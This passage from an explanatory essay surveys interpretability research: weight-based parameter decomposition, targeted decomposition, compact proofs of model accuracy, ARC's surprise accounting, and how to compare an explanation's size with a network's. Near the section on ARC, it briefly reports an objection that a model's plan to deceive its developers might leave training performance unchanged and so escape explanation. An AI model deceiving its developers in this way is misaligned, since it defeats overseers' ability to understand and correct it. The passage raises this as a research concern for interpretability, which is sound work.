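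The subcomponents in use also can't add up to the original weights alone. Layer 1's query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, is 768 by 768, but its 15 subcomponents in use each have rank one, so their sum has rank at most 15. A trained matrix almost always has a much higher rank, so the rest of its weights must be in the unused subcomponents and the remainder. The 9,972 subcomponents in use are therefore a complete account only if the rest has no effect on the model's behaviour, which is only approximately true.

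### Why splitting should stop

Dictionaries keep growing because narrower latents can always replace a broad one. The ablation rule is meant to prevent the same splitting in the weights.

Suppose a layer simply copies two numbers, and its inputs always point in one of the three triangle directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. Two subcomponents are enough to describe the layer, one for each number, but most inputs need both. A decomposition that splits could have three, one for each input direction:

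$$d_1d_1^{T}, \qquad d_2d_2^{T}, \qquad d_3d_3^{T}$$

On the input $d_1$ = (1, 0), the first of these correctly gives (1, 0) by itself. Each input then needs only one subcomponent, so a method that rewards sparsity and switches off everything unimportant would favor the split version.

With VPD, the output must also stay the same if any of the unimportant subcomponents are left on. Leaving on the one for $d_2$ changes the output to (1.25, −0.43), and leaving on all three gives (1.5, 0). Random or adversarial masks will expose these errors, and training will penalise them. The two-part version passes the test because, when the input is $d_1$, the subcomponent for the second number reads zero, so leaving it on changes nothing. The same rule excludes a lookup table with a separate component for each training example, since leaving on the components for other examples would change the output.

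To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition, allowing half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. The number in use, the sparsity and the accuracy all stayed about the same. By contrast, when they enlarged transcoders for the same model from 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew. The number of subcomponents in use has stayed flat in every model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

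This difference in growth matters more than the sizes at any one setting. If "4k" and "32k" mean 4,096 and 32,768 latents per layer, the smaller set of ordinary transcoders has 25 million parameters and the larger has 201 million, compared with 19 million weights in the four MLPs. The smaller set is therefore about as large as the decomposition, though it doesn't cover attention. But transcoder training doesn't establish 4,000 as the right number of latents, whereas the decomposition ended with roughly the same count from four different starting sizes.

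The number of parts is stable, but the parts themselves differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions the subcomponents write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on their output directions, but transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored only 0.44. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case different runs shouldn't be expected to agree.

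This low agreement also makes another piece of evidence about splitting weaker than the flat count. In a direct comparison of the small and large transcoders, 57% of the small one's latents had more than one close match in the large one. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%. A close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is about the average for the best match between VPD runs from different starting points. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no close match at all, which would keep the figure low whether or not any had split.

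### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The accuracy of the decomposition depends on which subcomponents stay on. The last column of the table gives the share of training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| What is on at each token | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
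| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents gives a worse result than leaving the others on at random, partly because training never scores the combination with all the others off. Bushnaq and colleagues left it out on purpose. They say that including it would make the score almost perfect without capturing any more of the model's computation, because the subcomponents could then be fitted to that one combination.

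They compare their 8–27% with the 10% for the GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced activations at only one layer. Their result looks better because it covers every layer, but it comes from a tiny model, and they warn that the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained. Even so, the parts identified as important leave out most of what the model learned in the last seven-eighths of its training.

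The model's predictions change much more when an optimiser adversarially adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The researchers measured this change using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
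| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the predictions are far worse than those of a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which would score at most 10.8.

We should expect some of this failure even from a correct decomposition. In the theoretical constructions, idle circuits add a little noise that mostly cancels, but an adversary that can switch off half of them can make the noise add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same settings for many passages of text, including in the test above, so that it has to find recurring faults. They don't know how robust a good decomposition should be, but they think theirs should be substantially more robust.

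An example from the web edition shows why the researchers consider adversarial tests worthwhile. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps this prediction. Six were enough with everything else switched off, and they raised the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb "lost". But when an adversary set the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents, chosen to withstand the adversary, gave a probability of 0.443 under attack. The original six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out most of the computation that normally leads to it, including whatever makes other words less likely.

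### The network that chooses the parts

In the stochastic method, the causal importance of each subcomponent came from its own very small network. VPD uses one large transformer for all of them. It takes in the activations that enter all 24 weight matrices and gives an importance value to each of the 38,912 subcomponents. It has eight layers with a width of 2,048. Leaving out biases, its size is

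| Part of the importance network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Input matrix, 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Eight transformer layers | 403 million |
| Output matrix, 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | 539 million |

That is 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain and eight times the size of the whole model. It can also read the tokens after the one it is scoring, which the language model can't do.

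Training it also takes a lot of computation. The researchers trained the language model on about 52 billion tokens and the decomposition on about 13 billion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the model.

Without the importance network, someone could still run all the subcomponents together, but would need a great many ablation experiments to find which 205 to look at on a given token. The researchers expect larger models to need a larger importance network.

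Even a perfect list of active subcomponents would not be a full explanation, because it doesn't describe how they affect each other when their outputs meet in the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured these interactions. In layer 0, most were weak, and many of the strong ones were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with nearly all the others. The layer 0 result is encouraging but preliminary, and layer 1 had many more strong interactions. The connections they draw between subcomponents show how strongly one affects another on a given prompt, but calculating the model's output would still require the original model.

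They have also tried grouping subcomponents that work together, with another description-length formula:

$$\sum_i s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is in use and $r_i$ is its total rank. The first term is the cost of naming the group each time, and the second is the cost of examining its contents, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. For two subcomponents that are used equally often, merging them shortens the description if

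$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the share of one's uses that coincide with the other's. With 10,000 groups, a pair that coincides half of the time should be merged if $\alpha$ is below 6.6, and a pair that coincides 90% of the time if it is below 60. The researchers didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely needed the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

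### Three ways to count active parts

To test whether VPD explains more with fewer active parts, Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. Because a subcomponent and a latent are different kinds of object, they counted active parts in three ways: the number active in each matrix or transcoder, the number that contribute to one MLP's output, and the total number of parameters in the active parts.

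The choice can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose VPD has eight active subcomponents in each of an MLP's two matrices, and a transcoder has 16 active latents.

| What is counted | VPD | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active parts per matrix or transcoder | 8 | 16 |
| Active parts per MLP output | 16 | 16 |
| Numbers in the active parts | 61,440 | 24,576 |

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder for this model also has 2,688 numbers on average, compared with 1,536 for an ordinary one, because it has several decoder lists.

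By all three counts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But the transcoders had been trained, as usual, to imitate each layer separately, while VPD is trained on the model's final predictions. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's general advantage disappeared. With 16 latents active per layer, the best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

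VPD's remaining advantage is that its accuracy depends less on the test conditions. The transcoders that scored 0.23 were trained and tested on the original model's activations. Transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they read activations already altered by earlier replacements. Those trained on altered activations failed when tested on the original ones. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. This is probably because the transcoders learned to correct for the particular errors they met in training, as well as to imitate the MLPs.

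VPD also splits attention layers, which has been difficult with dictionaries. In layer 1, two subcomponents that are important on nearly every token work together across several attention heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. A blind test measured how easily a language model could recognise what activates each part. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

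### Decomposing only what one wants to explain

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) splits out only the parts of the weights, called subcomponents, that a model uses on chosen inputs, because full decomposition takes a lot of compute. The rest of the weights form the remainder. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove any amount of the remainder, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output without it. On all other text, the remainder stays fully on. If training leaves out this other text, the subcomponents may reproduce the model's output on the chosen inputs, but editing them may disrupt unrelated behaviour.

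After trials on toy networks and two short prompts, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for every part of the same four-layer model that processes CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. These subcomponents contain 2.5 to 6.3 million numbers, or 9–22% of the decomposed weights. A model built from them alone predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original, but it failed on every other language tested, and in English it tended to predict "the" every time.

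They then moved to a twelve-layer model with 85 million weights outside its token table, about the size of GPT-2 Small. The model had memorised that "import numpy as" is followed by "np" and "import pandas as" by "pd", the usual short names for two Python libraries. The decomposition of these two prompts had 248 subcomponents, which together contain fewer than a million numbers if the model has GPT-2 Small's dimensions.

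Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased the model's completion of that prompt and left its behaviour on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is good evidence that the subcomponents do what their labels suggest, since they had not been trained to be swapped. In an earlier edit to the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues changed one subcomponent so that the model would turn every text emoticon into a surprised face, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects.

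A targeted decomposition is small partly because it leaves most of the network unexplained, in a remainder with as many numbers as the original weights. The parts also describe the model only on the kinds of activation that the chosen inputs produce, so they aren't simply a subset of the parts from a full decomposition. If the model has two mechanisms for the same task, one may be left in the remainder because the other is enough to reproduce the output. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that full decomposition has this problem too, and that memorised phrases are a relatively easy case for editing.

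## Must an explanation be shorter than the network, or only shorter than its behaviour?

An explanation's size can be compared with that of the network's weights or that of its behaviour, meaning its output on every possible input. The behaviour would take far more space to write out. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has $2^{180}$ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Two research programmes use behaviour as the baseline, and both allow an explanation to be larger than the weights, but so far researchers have applied them only to very small or untrained networks.

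### Explanation as compression

Some philosophers have long held that to explain is to account for a lot with a little. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, lets us derive several separate gas laws from the mechanics of molecules. But it is hard to say what counts as one fact, since "and" can join any two into one. Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead, most fully in 1989. On his account, a good theory lets us derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns.

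The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, described a theory as a program that prints the observations. On his account, the theory explains the observations only if the program is shorter than they are.

These accounts compare a theory with the observations, not with the object that produced them. A theory of planetary motion has to be shorter than the record of the planets' positions, and the size of the planets is irrelevant. For a neural network, the observations are its outputs. By Chaitin's standard, the weights are an excellent theory because they specify every output, but people understand very little from reading them.

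Bonini's paradox is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as difficult as the system itself. A network's weights are the extreme case, because they describe the network completely but are as hard to understand as the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that it isn't clear why anyone would want a highly complex abstraction of a network when the network can serve as its own causal model.

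### Longer explanations that are easier to read

How easy an explanation is to understand depends on its organisation as well as its completeness, the factor identified in the paradox. For example, programmers write source code for people to read, and a compiler translates it into machine code for a computer to run. The source code can be longer than the machine code and still be much easier to understand.

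A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year that isn't divisible by 400. An optimised program might instead check that the year is divisible by 4, and that it either isn't divisible by 25 or is divisible by 16. The two tests always agree, but the role of centuries is harder to see in the second. A programmer would probably write the first, with a named step for each exception and a comment on why it exists. This source code has more characters than the compiled test has bytes, but a reader can check it one step at a time.

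People can also read a feature dictionary a few entries at a time. But nobody can turn a dictionary alone back into the network, whereas a compiler can turn source code into a working program, which shows that nothing is missing from the code.

A closer parallel comes from *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies mathematical explanations of neural networks. One network in the collection reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second-largest. It has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and it is right 95.3% of the time. After studying it, the researchers built a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy. For each position, the new network works out the largest of the other nine numbers. This takes 22 hidden neurons and 726 parameters, 1.7 times as many parameters as the original.

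The larger network is much easier to explain, but it mainly explains the task rather than the trained network. The researchers understood five of the trained network's 16 neurons reasonably well and could not match most of the others to anything in their own version.

### What else makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted a principled way to choose between explanations because interpretability researchers sometimes disagree about the same network. In one case, two groups had each published what looked like a valid explanation of a model, and the two were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science, and simplicity is among those they consider most important. They distinguish three ways to measure it, which give very different results for the running example:

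| Measure | What it counts | The widest Gemma 3 1B dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | Entities | 1,048,576 latents, or perhaps 50 on one token |
| Conciseness | Bits in the description | 39 billion |
| Complexity | Bits in the shortest program that generates it | Unknown, but few for someone with the model and the training text |

They regard the choice of measure as an open question. Until researchers settle it, "simpler than the network" has no single meaning.

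Another of their criteria, co-explanation, makes the idea of unification precise. It measures how much better an explanation $E$ predicts several observations together than separately:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose the explanation is that two lights always show the same colour, red or green with equal probability. Each light is red with probability ½, so if the lights were unrelated, both would be red with probability ¼. Under the explanation, that probability is ½, twice as high, so the co-explanation is 1 bit. Unification is the average co-explanation over the observations one would expect if the explanation were true.

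Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate sparse autoencoders poorly on unification. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They do give sparse autoencoders some credit for co-explanation, because one dictionary has to account for every activation at a layer.

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Their test is whether any small change would lower

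$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ is the explanation's complexity. If $k$ is the description length at 16 bits per number, one latent in the Gemma dictionary adds 36,864 bits. It is worth adding only if it makes the data more predictable by at least that much. Researchers rarely apply such a test when they widen a dictionary, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a sign that the extra latents are ad hoc. Of the methods they review, they find compact proofs the most promising. (Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs.)

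### Explanations as proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of a model into proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain percentage. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the model's weights and a general argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's accuracy. Because the general argument is short, the paper measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program.

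At one extreme, the program can run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. At the other, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. An explanation is useful if it gives a better bound for the same amount of work, or the same bound for less work.

Their test model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream, for a total of 8,320 weights. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points and tried 102 proof strategies on each. They also checked the approach on 604 more models with other sequence lengths. The table gives average results for the main strategies.

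| Proof | Operations | Operations per weight | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 17 billion | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 4,000 | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ (2.1 million) | 250 | 70.2% |

The model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one, such as from 49 to 50, multiplies the attention by about 3.4.

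The second proof in the table depends on a property of one-layer attention models. In the input (10, 3, 50, 20), the last number has a special role because the model makes its prediction there. Some simpler inputs also end in 20 and have 50 as their largest number, but contain at most one other number, either 10 or 3. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on (10, 3, 50, 20). The proof therefore has to check only the various arrangements of at most $64^3$, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers.

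The third proof avoids even these combinations by finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately. This takes much less computation, but the resulting bound can be much looser than necessary. Suppose one part lowers the right answer's score by 10 in some cases, and another part raises it by 10 in the same cases, give or take 1. Together they never lower the score by more than 1, but adding their separate worst cases gives a possible drop of 11. Moving the predictable part of the second contribution into the first before taking the worst cases cancels the tens and brings the bound back to 1. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls from 70% to 35% for about the same number of operations.

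Gross and colleagues also estimated how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Treating the model as a black box leaves about 1.07 billion, one for each of 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof that checks three numbers at a time leaves about 16,000, and the proofs that need less computation leave 4,000 to 8,000. The three-number proof therefore leaves about twice as many free numbers as the model has weights, but only about 1/65,000 as many as a full table of the model's behaviour. It would fail a test that required explanations to be smaller than the network, even though it clearly captures something about how the network works.

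### When small errors add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes each part of a network approximately, leaving a small error in each. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof unless the explanation includes a reason for it.

As in the adversarial tests of parameter decomposition, the worst case can be far larger than the typical one, and the gap can multiply with depth. A worst-case estimate that is ten times too high after one layer could be 10,000 times too high after four. Gross and colleagues found that error bounds can compound even within a single layer. Their model's rule for attention is the product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of the whole product was accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was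 orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but a compact proof is meant to save that work.

They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, large networks may have no compact proofs, however well people understand the networks.

### A proof has to read the weights

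The max-of-four model had no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to models that have one. These models add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Researchers had already explained most of how such networks do this, but they had checked what the MLP does only by running it on every input.

In the new explanation, the MLP approximates an integral by adding up rectangles, with one rectangle per neuron. The two inputs are $a$ and $b$, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, and together they approximate

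$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The formula predicts that each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, and this was almost exactly true in the model studied most closely.

Yip and colleagues wanted a bound they could compute in time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which they call the information-theoretic limit. The MLP has 131,072 weights, so running it on all 3,481 pairs takes about 456 million multiplications, while reading each weight and each input once takes about 135,000 steps. The program must read every weight because an unread one could have any value, including one that ruins the model's accuracy. By this measure, a proof about a particular network can't be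 shorter than the network, and at best it takes a small number of steps per weight.

They reached that speed, but the error bound they proved was loose. For the main nonlinear part of the MLP, they proved that the error of the integral approximation is at most 48–70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3–5%. In 100 of the 151 models they trained, every neuron had the matching frequencies that the explanation requires, so the approach works beyond a single example.

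### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), by Jacob Hilton, proposes a less strict standard. ARC had supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because they must account for every possible interaction between the parts. Similarly, about a tenth of the digits of π seem to be zeros, as one would expect if the digits had no pattern, but nobody has proved it.

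ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, in which researchers assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out and then make a best guess. For the max-of-four model, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But unlike a proof, the guess can be wrong if the researchers have missed some structure.

To judge such explanations, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits:

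$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term in surprise accounting counts the things in the explanation that could have been otherwise but happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation. This resembles a two-part code but has a different purpose. A two-part code would replace a complicated circuit that always outputs TRUE with the word "TRUE". Surprise accounting keeps the circuit and measures how well someone has explained why its output is always TRUE.

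Hilton's worked example is such a circuit. It has eight inputs, which feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final gate combines the results. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and some wires have a NOT, which reverses the signal. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
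|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits per TRUE. The pattern of NOTs makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. With the last pattern, one half is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always true and the final OR always outputs TRUE.

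### When a longer explanation stops being worthwhile

An addition to an explanation is worthwhile if it removes more surprise than it adds. The pattern of NOTs adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, so it is barely worth including on its own. The pattern of ANDs and ORs adds 7 bits and removes 91.

The same example shows how the two baselines differ. The circuit has 15 gates, each an AND or an OR, and 30 wires, each with or without a NOT, so describing it takes 45 bits. A 107-bit explanation is more than twice as long as that description but still far better than having no explanation. The best explanation needs only 23 bits because the circuit's other 22 bits don't affect the result.

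In *AlgZoo*, Alignment Research Center researchers use this to define full understanding as a total surprise no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the model, which can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. An explanation therefore improves on having none if its total surprise is below that of the unexplained behaviour, but it can count as full understanding only if its total is no larger than the number of bits in the weights.

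Applied to the running example, the two limits are far apart. Suppose Gemma 3 1B needs an average of 4 bits to encode the next token, compared with 18 for a uniform guess. Its success is then worth 14 bits of surprise per token, or 14 trillion bits over a trillion tokens. An explanation that removed all of this could contain 39 billion bits, as many as the widest dictionary, and still cost about 360 times less than having no explanation. It would not be full understanding, because the weights take up only 16 billion bits. (The dictionary itself explains far less than this.)

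These bits measure surprise rather than length on the page. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form adds no surprise, however long the result is, and neither does a deduction that would hold for any weights. A readable explanation could therefore be longer than the weights and still count as full understanding. A lookup table can also be good enough if a network has memorised a set of facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

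The bit counts depend on which alternatives one considers possible. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit if the only alternative is an AND, but 4 bits if the gate could be any of the 16 functions of two inputs. This choice changes little for a circuit, but nobody has a natural list of alternatives for the parts of a language model.

Another difficulty is that the method favours whatever matters most to the behaviour being explained. A contributor to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* objected that a model's plan to deceive its developers might make no difference to its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance would not need to include the plan. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the centre now had much clearer answers to most such questions, but that these answers might not be more comforting.

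### Full understanding of ten parameters

The smallest network that *AlgZoo* analyses in detail has ten parameters. It reads two numbers and gives the position of the smaller one, with about one error in 13,000. The explanation divides the possible inputs into regions in which the network behaves linearly. Its total surprise is about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them
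- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for two regions in which the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,000.

The network's ten weights take up 160 bits at 16 bits each. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, so 40 bits is a plausible estimate of the amount of optimisation. The researchers are fairly comfortable calling this full understanding.

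The same approach fails for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Checking them one by one would soon take far more bits than the weights contain. In January 2026, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Its researchers had not managed to explain the 432-parameter network, the next largest they had seriously studied. In August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

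### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a goal it considers easier than full understanding, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. ARC instead looks for estimates that come from analysing the weights and are at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. This still compares the analysis with the network's behaviour, but only with a sample of it.

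A single neuron shows the difference. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output after the ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. This formula gives the average without running the neuron, whereas averaging 100 random runs estimates it with a typical error of about 0.06.

In May 2026, ARC extended this to whole networks. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as averages and variances, for each layer in turn. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) explains that this gives more accurate estimates than sampling for wide MLPs, in theory and in experiments. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

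*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the technical paper, states that its result covers only networks with random weights, before any training. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, handling what training adds, to be much harder. Random weights are also the case where assuming no structure works best.

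The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current idea for trained networks is that someone should point out the structure by compressing it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer uses the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. As with a trained dictionary, a short program could specify the whole network by repeating its training, but it would take a very long time to run. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster. On this view, an explanation has to be longer for people to be able to use it in a reasonable time. He adds that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

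Neither programme has come close to explaining a large language model. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi reviewed compact proofs in 2025, nobody knew how to get useful bounds for much larger models with noise from superposition. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that people can measure how many random maths problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves, but can't predict the result by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations that would allow such predictions very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the model was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

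## What would a fair size comparison count?

A fair comparison has to match the explanation with the weights that do the same work, at the same accuracy, and count both in bits. Even then, the result depends on what the reader already has and wants to do. VPD, the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, ranges from 0.7 to 20 times the size of the weights it explains under different reasonable choices.

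### The same layers and the same inputs

A fair comparison sets the widest Gemma 3 1B dictionary against the 678 million weights in the token table and the first fourteen layers, rather than against one layer or the whole model, because those weights produce the activations the dictionary describes. By that count, the dictionary is 3.6 times as large. VPD leaves out its model's token table, so it should be compared with the 28.3 million weights in the layers.

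People who build dictionaries might object that a dictionary lists what the stream contains and isn't meant to explain how the layers put it there. On that view, no set of weights is the right thing to compare its size with. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that even a very small dictionary would not be a short explanation of the weights.

A fair comparison also requires the explanation and the network to cover the same inputs. A model's weights handle any text, while some explanations cover only one kind, such as the decomposition for CSS. A narrow explanation should be compared with the smallest network that handles the same kind of text. Researchers seldom train such a network, so the published ratios of explanation size to network size are probably too low for narrow explanations.

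### The same accuracy

When a dictionary's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's own activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A smaller model could match that performance, so a fair comparison should compare the dictionary with fewer weights than GPT-4 has.

A common rule of thumb is that the best model size grows with the square root of the training compute, so a model with 10% of the compute would have about 32% of the parameters. If the Gemma dictionary were as inaccurate as GPT-4's, which is only an assumption, a fair comparison model would have 214 million weights instead of 678 million, and the ratio of dictionary size to model size would rise from 3.6 to 11. For VPD, keeping the important parts recovers 12–27% of the compute, depending on how the other parts are treated, so the comparison model would have 10 to 15 million weights. The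 rule is especially rough for VPD because the small model it explains was trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, while the rule assumes about 20.

A single accuracy figure also reflects one choice about how much detail to include. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing VPD's nearly yes-or-no importance values with a sliding cut-off. One decomposition could then give short, rough descriptions as well as long, accurate ones, and researchers could compare sizes at every level of accuracy.

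Some researchers would reject the smaller rival, because two models with the same loss may work differently inside. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) supports them. It finds that perplexity, a standard measure based on the loss, can miss damage to a dictionary's latents caused by quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits. The experiments keep the dictionary fixed and change only the model's weights, so any change in the latents comes from the model. I would therefore report two ratios, one against the original weights and one against the smaller rival. The first is more useful to someone who wants to explain the original model's mistakes.

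### How many bits a weight holds

In a parameter count, a coarse 4-bit number and a precise 32-bit number each count as one parameter. Counting bits avoids this, but it requires deciding how many bits a weight needs.

One approach is to measure how much a model can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The information in such a dataset is known exactly, and whatever the model can predict, it must have memorised:

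$$\text{memorised bits} = H(\text{data}) - H(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

Suppose each token is one of 1,024 equally likely symbols, so it carries 10 bits. If the trained model's predictions allow each token to be encoded in 4 bits, the model has memorised 6 bits per token. As the dataset grows, the total number of memorised bits levels off, and that plateau is the model's capacity.

The plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models averaged 3.51 bits when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

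Other tasks give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a method similar to that of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels, and found 0.78 bits. So capacity depends on the task and the training as well as the weights.

These figures set a lower limit on the space needed to store a model. If a model has memorised 3.6 bits per weight, no method can store it in less space without losing some of what it memorised. Even 3.6 bits per weight may not be enough, because the model may also need bits for things unrelated to memorised data.

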